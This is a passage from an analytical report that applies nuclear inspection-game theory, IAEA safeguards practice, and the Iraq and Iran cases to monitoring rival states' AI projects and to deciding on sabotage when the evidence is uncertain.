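In nuclear safeguards, a false alarm usually leads to an investigation that clears it up. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) studied surprise visits to nuclear facilities and concluded that inspectors could ignore false alarms when planning visits. In their model, false alarms change the best timing only in proportion to αf/d, which Avenhaus and Krieger expect to be very small.

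That conclusion doesn't carry over to a state that answers alarms with sabotage. A project that complied loses as much from a mistaken attack as a violator loses from a justified one, so f = b, and the compliance condition becomes

β ≤ b(1 − α) / (b + d).

With b = 9, d = 3 and α = 5 percent, the threat deters as long as monitoring misses no more than about 71 percent of violations. When α is 50 percent, the limit falls to 37.5 percent.

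The same condition can be written as (1 − α − β)b ≥ βd. A compliant project is attacked with probability α and a violator with probability 1 − β, so a violation raises the probability of attack by 1 − α − β. Only this increase deters violations. If monitoring raised alarms about half of all compliant projects and half of all violators, the increase would be zero, and even a devastating threat would not deter violations.

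The next table compares the illustrative test's miss probability with the highest miss probability that still deters violation, for a modest gain from violating (d = 3) and a very large one (d = 90). The loss from sabotage is 9 in both cases.

| False alarm probability | Miss probability of the test | Highest that deters, d = 3 | Highest that deters, d = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 74% | 9.0% |
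| 5% | 56% | 71% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 26% | 60% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 7% | 37.5% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 3.0% | 26% | 3.2% |

For the modest gain, treating every false alarm as a real one raises the smallest α that deters only from about 1.5 to 1.6 percent, because so few alarms are needed. For the very large gain, the inspector has to catch nearly every violation, and with this test it can do so only by attacking about 63 percent of the compliant projects it checks. If a false alarm lowered the inspectee's payoff by 1 instead of 9, attacking about 45 percent would be enough, but that would still be an absurd policy.

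Better evidence helps far more. Averaging four independent readings halves the random scatter, so a violation stands out by 3 standard deviations instead of 1.5. The false alarm probability needed for d = 90 then falls from 63 to about 5 percent. But collecting more readings takes time. Avenhaus and Okada show that if neither side cares when a violation is detected, an inspector need not raise an alarm until the last stage of a series of checks, when it has the most information. Well before then, an AI project might pass the point where sabotage can undo its advance.

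In one of the models in Avenhaus and Krieger's book, the violator keeps gaining until the inspector detects the violation. If the gain is large enough compared with the penalty, no false alarm probability the inspector announces will deter a violation, because the violator would keep what it gained before the inspection even if the test never missed.

Sabotage also makes the commitment much harder to keep. If the announced policy works, the inspectee always complies, so every alarm is false. The inspector has therefore promised to attack after an alarm that it has reason to believe is almost certainly false, whereas a nuclear inspectorate in the same position has promised only to investigate. A state could also announce that it will respond to an alarm with a demand for access or a second measurement, and resort to sabotage only if that confirms the violation. This would lower both α and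 f, but it would again take time.

### Rewards for the inspector

In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) found that stronger incentives for the inspector to enforce the law can increase the number of violations when the inspector moves first.

The game used here can produce such an effect if the inspector profits from catching violators. Suppose an agency loses only 10 from each undetected violation and receives a bonus for each one it detects. It still has to inspect half the time to secure compliance, and each inspection still misses half of all violations. If it announces a rate just under 50 percent, everyone violates and it detects about a quarter of the violations. With a bonus of 20, it earns an average of 5 from detected violations and loses 7.5 from undetected ones, so it prefers to announce 50 percent and have no violations. Doubling the bonus to 40 raises its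 average earnings to 10, which exceeds the 7.5 loss, so it prefers the lower rate, at which everyone violates.

This is the opposite of what happens without commitment, when a more motivated inspector lowers the violation rate, as in Rauhut's 2015 experiment. The danger for AI monitoring is probably slight for a government as a whole, because a rival's secret advance would hurt it far more than exposing one could help it. The danger is more plausible within a government. An intelligence service that gains budget and prestige by uncovering violations, but gets no credit for years without them, has some reason to prefer a policy that allows some violations.

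### Whether an intelligence service can commit

Avenhaus and Okada say that various international safeguards systems already use the leadership principle. An intelligence service would find this harder, because it protects its sources by hiding what it watches, how often and how well. A rival could not rely on the service's claim to be watching closely, because a service that had halved its effort would make the same claim.

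The rival would not learn the truth from experience either. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) analyzes silent inspections, which the inspectee notices only if the inspector raises a false alarm. Covert monitoring of an AI project is similar. A project that stays below the threshold could go years without any sign of surveillance, and its managers couldn't tell whether the inspector was monitoring carefully, with few false alarms, or had stopped looking.

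Reputation might substitute for a formal pledge. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, models a single long-lived inspector facing a population of short-lived, imperfectly rational offenders. This inspector constantly meets new offenders and can consider how its behavior today will affect theirs later. A state watching a rival's AI program, by contrast, has perhaps a handful of large projects to monitor. It might have to wait years for a violation it could expose, and it could lose its intelligence source by exposing one.

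Monitoring that is expensive to set up but cheap to run is a more promising substitute. Once a state has launched a satellite or installed a sensor, the inspection cost h that it would save by stopping is small. A rival that can see this doesn't need a promise that the monitoring will continue. This works less well for false alarms, because analysts who expect compliance will tend to explain away an odd reading, and better equipment doesn't commit them to taking it seriously.

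### What a published quota would change

With an agreement, the two sides could write the inspection policy down. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities the inspectee can verify, and suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomizing device to decide when they happen. Unlike an intelligence service, the inspector could then commit to the policy, because the inspectee would see each draw and each visit and would know if the inspector broke the agreement by skipping one.

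Deterrence depends on whether the treaty fixes the frequency of inspections or their number. Suppose there are two periods, the inspectee would lose as much if caught violating as it would gain if not caught, and an inspection never misses a violation. If the quota is one inspection in total, von Stengel's solution has the inspector use it in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save it for the second. The inspectee complies in the first period, but one time in three it sees that the quota is used up and violates safely in the second. If the treaty instead called for a separate draw in each period with a 50 percent chance of inspection, the average would still be one inspection, and the inspectee would have no reason to violate in either period. The inspector would, however, need enough staff for two visits in case both draws called for one.

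An inspector limited to a fixed number of inspections can still gain something by concealing whether it has any left. Remote instruments might allow this, but on-site visits don't, because the hosts can count them.

A quota also doesn't guarantee the quality of inspections. The formulas multiply the inspection rate by the detection probability, so halving the chance that a visit reveals a violation has the same effect on a violator as halving the number of visits. The parties would have to agree on what inspectors may measure and what counts as an alarm, but publishing those details helps a violator design around them. A quota wouldn't cover undeclared data centers, so to find those the inspector would still depend on intelligence that it can't describe to the rival it hopes to deter.

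## Spreading inspections over time and across sites: the nuclear experience

Inspectors usually have a limited number of visits to spread over a year and more sites than they can cover. A violator can wait for a good moment or move to a site nobody is watching. Nuclear inspectors have faced both problems for decades.

### A few inspections over many periods

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written at RAND, set out the classic model. One application was a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments pick up a series of tremors, most of them earthquakes, and the inspector may visit the sites of only a few. In the model, each tremor is a period. The inspectee violates in at most one period and sees every visit, so it knows how many remain. An inspection catches a violation only if both happen in the same period.

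Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over three periods. The inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught, and the game is zero-sum. In the solution that von Stengel gives, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the inspector uses it with probability 1/3 in the second period and with certainty in the third.

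These rates come from working backward. In the third period, an inspector with an unused inspection will use it, so the inspectee complies and gets 0. In the second, suppose the inspector looks with probability p. Violating then gives the inspectee (1 − p)d − pb on average, where d and b are the same gain and loss as in the earlier formulas. Waiting gives pd, because the inspectee can violate safely in the third period if the inspector has used up its inspection. The two are equal when

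p = d / (2d + b).

When d and b are both 1, this is 1/3, and the inspectee expects to gain 1/3 from then on. In the first period, violating gives 1 − 2p and waiting gives p + (1 − p)/3. These are equal when p is 1/4, and the inspectee then does equally well with any of its plans.

| Inspectee's plan | Calculation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Violate in the first period | 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 1 | 1/2 |
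| Wait, then violate in the second | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1) | 1/2 |
| Violate only after the inspection has taken place | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 | 1/2 |

The value of the game to the inspector is therefore −1/2. Overall, the inspection falls in the first and second periods a quarter of the time each, and in the third half of the time. If all three periods were equally likely, the inspectee could wait for the inspection and violate afterward, for an average gain of 2/3. Inspecting more often in the last period makes waiting less attractive.

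Von Stengel's formula also covers longer games. For a year of twelve monthly periods, it gives the following average gains for an inspectee whose reward for an undetected violation is 1.

| Inspections in the year | Average gain, penalty equal to the reward | Average gain, penalty nine times the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.18 | less than 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |

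As with the two-period quota described earlier, a fixed quota never quite reduces the inspectee's gain to zero if there are fewer inspections than months. Deciding whether to inspect by a separate random draw each month avoids this problem. With the heavier penalty, a 10 percent chance of inspection every month removes the gain entirely and uses 1.2 inspections a year on average, while a fixed quota of one inspection leaves the inspectee with about half of the reward.

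### Violations that nobody noticed

Von Stengel generalizes Dresher's game by letting the inspectee violate several times, with a different reward each time. For example, an inspectee might steal nuclear material in several steps, with the last theft worth the most because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. The game ends when the inspector catches a theft, but the thief keeps the rewards for earlier ones.

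When an inspector has one inspection to use over three periods, allowing a second theft raises the average loss from 1/2 to 3/4 if each theft is worth 1. If the second theft is worth 10, the loss rises to 3. In all these cases, the inspector uses the inspection with probability 1/4 in the first period, 1/3 in the second if it is still unused, and 1 in the third if it is still unused.

This is convenient, because an inspector who stayed away in some period doesn't know whether a theft took place. If the inspectee wanted only one theft and has already succeeded, the inspector can no longer affect the outcome, so it loses nothing by acting as if the theft were still to come. Where more thefts are possible, the inspector doesn't need to know which theft comes next, because von Stengel assumes the penalty is always the same multiple of the reward at stake. The formula p = d/(2d + b) depends only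 on the ratio of b to d, so if both are ten times larger, p is still 1/3.

Von Stengel also proves that the schedule has this property only if the penalty rises in step with the reward. Suppose the second theft were worth 10 but still carried a penalty of 1. With two periods left, the inspector should then look with probability 10/21, or 48 percent, if the first theft has already succeeded, compared with 33 percent if it hasn't. The inspector would therefore have to guess whether it had succeeded. A threat of sabotage probably resembles this case, because the gain from one more secret step could rise steeply as an AI project nears its goal, while the damage a rival can do to a data center rises much less.

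### When the gain grows until someone notices

In Dresher's model, the inspector must catch a violation in the period when it occurs. Avenhaus and Krieger call such models "critical time" games and contrast them with "playing for time" games, where the violator gains more the longer it goes undetected. They trace both ideas to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs worldwide. The agency's stated objective is the timely detection of any diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

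Avenhaus analyzes a facility over one year. A thorough inspection at the end of the year always reveals a violation, and Avenhaus asks how much an extra, lighter inspection during the year would help. A violator gains d from a full year without detection, or d/2 from six months, and loses b when detected, whenever that happens. With no interim inspection, a violation that starts on 1 January yields d − b, so it is deterred only if b is larger than d.

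If there is also an interim inspection at midyear, which is error-free and visible to the inspectee, a violator can start in January and be caught after six months, or start just after the inspection and be caught at the end of the year. Either way the violator's payoff is d/2 − b, so any penalty above d/2 deters, half of what is needed without the interim inspection.

If the interim inspection misses a violation with probability β and raises a false alarm with probability α, at a cost of f to the inspectee, the inspectee complies when

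b > (d + fα) / (2 − β).

Suppose the violator gains 1 a month, so d = 12. To deter a violation, the penalty must exceed 12 without an interim inspection and 6 with a perfect one. If the inspection misses half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 8, and the best date moves from midyear to the end of April. A violator who starts in January is then equally likely to go undetected for four months or twelve, an average of eight, and one who starts just after the inspection also has eight months. A false alarm probability of 5 percent, with f = 1, raises the required penalty by only about 0.03.

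If the penalty is larger than it needs to be to deter a violation, the inspector can choose from a range of dates. With a perfect inspection and a penalty of 8, an inspection on any date between the end of April and the end of August deters a violation. Marc Kilgour, another game theorist, named this range the cone of deterrence.

The inspector does better still if the inspectee can't see the interim inspection, because a violator can then no longer wait for the visit and start afterward. The inspector picks a random date in roughly the first 63 percent of the year, with later dates somewhat more likely. If the inspection is error-free, a violator expects about 4.4 months before detection whether it starts in January or later within that range, so a penalty above 4.4 is enough to deter it. Avenhaus and Krieger mention remote surveillance as a form of inspection that the other side may not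 notice. Intelligence gathering has the same advantage, as long as the rival believes it is happening.

More visits shorten the gaps between inspections. If inspections are perfect and visible, the penalty needed to deter violations is proportional to the longest gap. For example, eleven such visits at monthly intervals would leave no violation undetected for more than a month, so a penalty above 1 would be enough.

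### How the IAEA turns this into practice

These models require both sides' payoffs as inputs, and the IAEA doesn't try to estimate them. Its 2022 safeguards glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though likely to be higher when the agency is better at detection. The agency instead sets technical goals for how much missing material it must be able to detect and how soon.

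The first goal is based on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The second is based on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
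| High enriched uranium in pure compounds such as oxide | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Low enriched uranium contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and high enriched uranium contains 20 percent or more. The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and prepared every other part of the bomb, and they leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

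A timeliness goal then sets how often inspectors should check. For a significant quantity of high enriched uranium, the goal is one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which is longer than the conversion time for either the metal or its pure compounds. A well-prepared state that took the material the day after an inspection could in principle have the weapon's metal parts ready before the next one. The goal looks like a compromise between safety and the burden that inspectors and plant operators can accept.

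The agency also sets detection probabilities. The glossary gives the example of an inspection of fresh fuel with a 50 percent chance of finding gross defects, such as a dummy in place of a real fuel assembly. Under the earlier limit on the probability of a miss, b/(b + d), a 50 percent chance of detection deters only if the state loses at least as much from detection as it gains from success. Inspectors achieve the required probability by checking a random sample. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers and a state must empty five of them to obtain a significant quantity. Checking 13 at random gives about a 51 percent chance of opening at least one of the five, and checking 37 gives about 91 percent. If one container held enough for a bomb, inspectors would have to check 50 for a 50 percent chance. Sampling works because a violator needs a minimum amount, and the same calculation applies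 to random checks of AI chips.

How much warning the inspectee gets also matters. The IAEA had given Iran 14 days' notice of the scheduled inspections that Iran blocked in 2025. Two weeks may be long enough to hide the fact that plutonium is missing, though not to recover it. For example, an inspectee could borrow material from another facility for the duration of an inspection, which the glossary lists as a known method of concealment. The agency therefore uses short-notice random inspections where conditions allow, to leave little time for this. It may also carry out some routine inspections without notice.

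Most of the IAEA's monitoring happens between visits. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. An inspector who finds a broken seal or a gap in the camera footage learns about something that happened weeks before, so a visit doesn't have to coincide with the violation, as it must in Dresher's game. The IAEA reported slightly over 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. The average site therefore gets only two or three a year, though a site with weapons-usable material gets many more than one with a little natural uranium.

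### Dividing effort among sites

With many sites and too few inspectors, the obvious rule is to inspect where a violator would gain most. Avenhaus reports that arms control models support this rule, and that violations concentrate at the same sites. Suppose a state loses 9 if inspectors catch it, and could gain 9, 3 or 1 by violating at one of three sites. If inspections never miss a violation, deterrence at each site requires an inspection rate of d/(b + d), where d is the gain from violating there and b is the loss if caught. These rates add up to 0.85 inspections per period. The last column shows what happens if the inspector can make only 0.5 inspections per period and wants to keep the violator's best average gain as low as possible.

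| Gain at the site | Inspection rate that deters | Rate with 0.5 inspections available |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

With the smaller budget, a violator gains 1.8 on average at either of the first two sites. The third site gets no inspections, because even a violator certain to succeed there would gain only 1. So leaving a site uninspected can be reasonable, provided that the inspector has estimated the gains correctly.

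The best way to divide inspection effort also depends on how quickly the chance of detection rises with effort. Avenhaus and Kilgour's *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (2004) models one inspector who must cover two inspectees. If the first hours of work reveal most of what there is to find, the inspector should divide its time between them. But if it learns little until it has examined almost everything, it should choose one inspectee at random and put all its effort there. For instance, suppose half the effort gives a 25 percent chance of detecting a violation and all of it makes detection certain. Splitting the effort evenly then gives each inspectee a 25 percent chance of being caught if it cheats, while choosing one at random gives each a 50 percent chance.

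A random choice between countries could be hard to defend politically, since one would face a full inspection and the other none. According to *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011), the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as originally conceived stressed objectivity, which is a reason to divide effort by formal rules. The IAEA's Safeguards Criteria, which date from around 1990, did this by setting the frequency and intensity of checks for each type of facility according to the amount and type of nuclear material, regardless of the country. But such rules can only direct inspectors to places they know about.

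### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT. IAEA inspectors regularly inspected the nuclear material it had declared, but they missed a large secret program to enrich uranium for a weapon. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered the program and dismantled what remained of it.

Even if inspectors had visited the declared material every day and measured it without error, they would have had almost no chance of finding nuclear work elsewhere. *Inspection games in arms control*, a 1996 survey by Avenhaus and colleagues, lists the perceived failures in Iraq and North Korea among the challenges that drove the theory's later development.

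In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which aimed to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to accept. States that accept it report on more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity anywhere in the country, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then inspect less at some of the state's facilities. According to an EU statement to the IAEA's board, the agency has drawn this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63.

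The IAEA also changed how it divides its effort within each country. Its analysts now list the plausible paths by which a state could obtain one significant quantity. On one such path, the state takes used fuel from a declared store, secretly separates the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors need to catch only one of these steps. If they had independent chances of 40 percent of detecting each of the first two steps and 5 percent of detecting the third, they would have a 66 percent chance of detecting at least one. A state that can carry out every step at undeclared sites avoids the higher chance of detection at declared ones, so the agency also looks for signs such as unexplained purchases and traces of uranium in environmental samples.

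Inspectors had missed a real violation in Iraq before 1991, and the country was later the subject of a false alarm. In early 2003, IAEA inspectors who had returned there reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own searches also found no revived program.

### What happened to inspections in Iran after the attacks

Iran is the most recent state whose nuclear program was both inspected and attacked. Israel began striking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA halted its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In early July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. An agreement on resuming inspections was reached in September, but Iran declared it void in November.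 The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which is about ten significant quantities. In June 2026, a year after the inspectors left, it could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It had recently inspected only the power plant at Bushehr. It had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it couldn't go in. It also didn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the first attacks. In September, director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that its lack of information was a serious proliferation concern, according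 to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

The attacks damaged several plants and may have delayed any Iranian weapon. But a check that should happen every month has not happened for well over a year. The repeated games above end when a violation is detected, so they leave out any monitoring still needed afterward. After the attacks, though, Iran still had the uranium, or most of it, and the inspectors had lost track of it.

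### From nuclear material to AI

The mathematics of timing inspections applies almost unchanged to AI projects. An inspectee shouldn't be able to tell when the inspector has run out of visits. The gaps between visits should be no longer than the response window, and the sites where a violation would benefit the inspectee most should get the most attention. It is difficult to find the numbers to put into the formulas.

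Physics determines the critical mass, the amount of plutonium or uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, so it is the same in every country. The IAEA's significant quantity is a different figure that also allows for manufacturing losses, but states accept it as a working standard partly because the underlying physics isn't in dispute. No government or agency has an equivalent for AI. A treaty could specify a number of chips or a size of training run, but that threshold would be a judgment about what such a system might do, and better methods could soon make it too high. Without an agreed minimum, inspectors would also find it harder to determine how large a sample they need. The conversion times have no counterpart for AI either, since nobody knows how long the response window is.

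Instruments can also measure nuclear material's radiation and its mix of isotopes, which reveals something of its history, and a missing kilogram stays missing until someone returns it. Inspectors can easily count chips, but a chip that has just finished a forbidden training run looks the same as one that has been answering customers' questions. Unless the data center keeps records that its operator can't alter, an inspector has to arrive during the run, as in Dresher's game. One surprise visit on a random day of the year has about a one in four chance of catching a three-month run, whereas a single visit at the end of the year would always catch it if the records were reliable.

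The Iraqi experience applies more directly, because undeclared data centers would defeat inspections of declared ones in the same way. A state relying on sabotage also has to consider what happened in Iran. If it attacks one data center, its inspectors may lose access to all the others, just when its rival has the strongest reason to move chips to a new site.

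## Deciding to sabotage on uncertain evidence

In the formulas so far, a violator that gets caught always loses b. That is roughly true of a fine, but sabotage can fail or start a conflict. A government also has to order it, usually without knowing for certain that a violation occurred. The threat therefore deters only if the attack would probably work and leaders would launch it on the evidence they had.

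Calculations below that carry no source's name are this report's own, and their numbers are invented.

### When an attack can fail

Suppose an attack works with probability s, and a failed attack leaves the violator with its full gain, d. Assume for now that the inspector attacks whenever it detects a violation in time, and never attacks a project that complied. The violator's average payoff is then d − (chance of detection in time) × s × (b + d), so the threat deters when

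(chance of detection in time) × s ≥ d / (b + d).

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) derives a condition of the same form for an aggressor facing an alliance. The aggressor attacks if the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C), where B is its gain from an unanswered attack and C is its loss if the alliance retaliates.

Because the chance of detection can't exceed 1, no amount of monitoring will deter a violation if s is smaller than d/(b + d). The table gives the chance of timely detection needed for deterrence when the violator loses 9 from a successful attack.

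| Chance that an attack works | Gain of 3 | Gain of 9 | Gain of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 53% | 96% |
| 75% | 33% | 67% | Cannot deter |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | Cannot deter |
| 20% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

An inspector may get more than one attempt at sabotage. Four independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 94 percent of the time. But real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because defenders who survive a cyberattack will look for the vulnerability it used and fix it. Each new attempt also uses up part of the response window.

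Some attacks only delay a project, which has the same effect in the formula as a smaller b. If a violator loses 9 in an attack but still gets half of a gain of 90, it is 36 better off than if it had complied, and even the certainty of sabotage won't deter it. This seems a real possibility for AI, since an attack that wrecks a building full of chips may leave the developer with copies of its model weights elsewhere and the staff who know how to continue.

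### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a project has crossed the sabotage threshold, and then the inspector's monitoring raises an alarm. The monitoring detects 80 percent of real crossings and raises a false alarm for about 10 percent of compliant projects.

After an alarm, the probability that the project has crossed is only about 30 percent, even though monitoring detects 80 percent of crossings. Among 1,000 such projects, 50 would have crossed, and monitoring would raise an alarm about 40 of them. It would also raise an alarm about 95 of the 950 that had complied, so only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real.

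This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds. An alarm is eight times as likely after a violation as after compliance (80 percent against 10), so it multiplies the odds of a violation by eight. The odds are 1 to 19 before the alarm and 8 to 19 after it. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the probability to about 77 percent, and a third to 96 percent. If the second source found nothing, the probability would fall to about 9 percent.

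However, independent sources may be hard to find. Two satellites that measure a data center's waste heat would both give a false alarm if the site was busy with permitted work. A human informant's errors are more likely to have different causes.

The starting estimate matters as much as the test. If the inspector had started at 1 percent, the first alarm would have raised the estimate to only about 7 percent. Starting from 20 percent, the estimate would have risen to 67 percent. Two agencies with identical readings could therefore disagree about whether to attack, and there is no record of past violations of AI agreements to show which agency's starting estimate was right.

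### How sure a government must be

Let V be what the inspector gains, on average, by attacking a project that has really crossed the threshold, compared with leaving it alone. Let K be what it loses by attacking one that hasn't. If the inspector believes that a violation has occurred with probability π, an attack brings πV − (1 − π)K on average. It pays when

π > K / (K + V).

In the running example, the inspector loses 100 from an undetected violation and 20 from one that it detects and stops, so V is 80. If the inspector also loses 20 from a wrongful attack, sabotage is justified when it believes the chance of a violation is above 20 percent. An alarm that puts the chance at 30 percent would therefore justify sabotage, even though the attack would hit an innocent project seven times in ten. The threshold is this low because the example assumes that the loss from a wrongful attack is only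 a quarter of the gain from a justified one.

That is probably too low for most attacks. K includes the rival's retaliation, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states restrain one another by threatening sabotage. K also includes the loss of assurance and the loss of access for inspectors, which happened in Iran.

V depends on the chance that the attack fails. Suppose the attack lowers the inspector's payoff by 20 whether or not it works, and stopping the violation raises it by 100. If the attack is certain to work, V is 80 as before. If it works half the time, V falls to 30 and the required belief rises to 40 percent, so the alarm is no longer enough to justify attacking. At a 20 percent chance of success, V is zero and attacking is never worthwhile.

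The rungs of the escalation ladder differ in both respects. In the next table, stopping a violation is again worth 100, and the violator loses 9 if an attack succeeds.

| Form of sabotage | Chance it works | Inspector's cost if the rival had violated | Inspector's cost if the rival had complied | Belief needed | Largest gain it can deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly degrading a training run | 20% | 2 | 2 | 10% | 2.25 |
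| Cyberattack on a data center | 50% | 10 | 20 | 33% | 9 |
| Missile strike | 90% | 50 | 100 | 71% | 81 |

The last column assumes that detection is certain and always in time. With these numbers, a 30 percent alarm justifies only one form of sabotage, which is too weak to deter even a gain of 3. The missile strike could deter a gain of 81, but the inspector would use it only after two or three independent alarms. A state might respond by starting with weaker sabotage and escalating as its evidence improved. That is sensible if the weaker attack gives the state more time, though it may also alert the rival and make the next attack harder.

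### How often the rival would still cross

The 5 percent estimate of what a rival will do can't stay fixed, because the rival knows that an alarm may lead to an attack. Suppose violating brings a gain of 3, and an attack always works and leaves the target with a loss of 9, whether or not it has violated. If the inspector attacked after every alarm, a violator would lose 6.6 on average and a compliant project 0.9, so the rival would comply. As in the earlier games, the inspector would then have no reason to attack.

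The two pressures balance when an alarm leaves the inspector indifferent between attacking and waiting. If the rival violates with probability q, the odds of a violation after an alarm are q/(1 − q) multiplied by (1 − β)/α. Setting these equal to K/V gives

q / (1 − q) = (K/V) × α / (1 − β).

With K/V = 1/4 and α/(1 − β) = 1/8, the odds of a violation are 1 to 32, or a rate of about 3 percent. The formula has the same form as the one for the false-alarm inspection game without commitment. It assumes that both sides know all the payoffs and error rates, that the rival acts in secret, and that the inspector decides once, after a single check, and can't commit to a decision beforehand.

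The inspector must attack after about 34 percent of alarms to make the rival indifferent as well. The rival then loses about 0.3 on average whether it violates or complies.

Only one alarm in five is real at this balance, and better monitoring doesn't change that share. Suppose monitoring improves to detect 95 percent of violations and raise false alarms about only 1 percent of compliant projects. The violation rate falls from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent, and the chance of a mistaken attack also falls. But because violations are rarer, the share of alarms that are real, K/(K + V), is still only 20 percent. Leaders with excellent monitoring would therefore have the same doubt about each alarm, but they would face it much less often.

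This balance no longer holds if the gain is large enough. With a gain of 90 and the original monitoring, if the inspected party expected an attack after every alarm, violating would still yield 10.8 on average, against −0.9 for complying. It would therefore violate, and the inspector, knowing this, would do best to attack without waiting for an alarm.

### Attacks on hidden weapons programs

Political scientists and economists have studied the same problem for nuclear weapons, often with the 2003 invasion of Iraq in mind. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, which its adversaries can try to deter. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it. If the investment may go unseen, a state is tempted to build the weapons before its adversaries can stop it. Its adversaries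 know this and may strike without conclusive evidence. According to a later paper by Jelnov and colleagues, Debs and Monteiro argue that the Iraq war happened because Iraq couldn't credibly promise not to develop nuclear weapons and the United States couldn't establish that it wasn't doing so.

That later paper, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser's *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (2017), quantifies how accurate the intelligence has to be. One country secretly decides whether to build a bomb. Its enemy has an intelligence system that is right with the same known probability whether or not there is a bomb, and then decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only if the bomb exists, but would rather attack by mistake than leave a real bomb alone. The country can also prove its innocence by opening its facilities, which harms some regimes more than others. The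 paper notes that, unlike an inspector in a typical inspection game, this attacker can't establish a violation with certainty before it acts.

When accuracy is above a critical level, the enemy attacks after some alarms but never without one. The formulas for the enemy's belief after an alarm and for the odds that the country builds the bomb then have the same form as the two derived above. When accuracy is below that level and the country wants the bomb badly enough, the enemy attacks after every alarm and sometimes without one.

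In one example, intelligence is right 80 percent of the time, which is below the critical level. Nine countries in ten would rather suffer an attack than open their facilities, and 82 percent of those build the bomb. The overall chance of an attack is 73 percent. Even when such a country has not built a bomb and intelligence correctly reports that, the enemy attacks 37.5 percent of the time. In the same model, raising the accuracy of intelligence to 95 percent, with nothing else changed, would lower the chance of a bomb from 74 percent to about 6 percent and the chance of an attack from 73 percent to about 9 percent.

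Both sides have a strong reason to want accurate monitoring. Jelnov and colleagues find that better intelligence raises the builder's payoff too, because it lowers the risk of an attack. They suggest that a country might even gain by leaking information to the enemy's spies. But the argument depends on the accuracy being common knowledge. If an AI developer wrongly thought its rival's intelligence was poor, it would build as if that were true, and the better intelligence would not deter it.

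Both models also assume that states know how the weapon would change the balance of power. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities. Power shifts can still cause wars, but models that leave out this uncertainty predict too many wars. The uncertainty seems especially relevant to AI, where governments disagree about how much a given advance would be worth. A leader who doubts that a rival's system would bring lasting dominance has a lower V and needs stronger evidence to order an attack.

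### Running out of patience

A government watching a weapons program can usually wait another month for more evidence. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how long it will keep waiting. In the model, a program must complete two stages. In each period it may make progress, and the observing state may or may not learn which stage it has reached. The state attacks immediately if it learns that the program has reached the second stage. If it learns that the program is still in the first, it becomes less worried and its wait starts over. If it goes long enough without learning the stage, it attacks because it suspects the program has reached the second.

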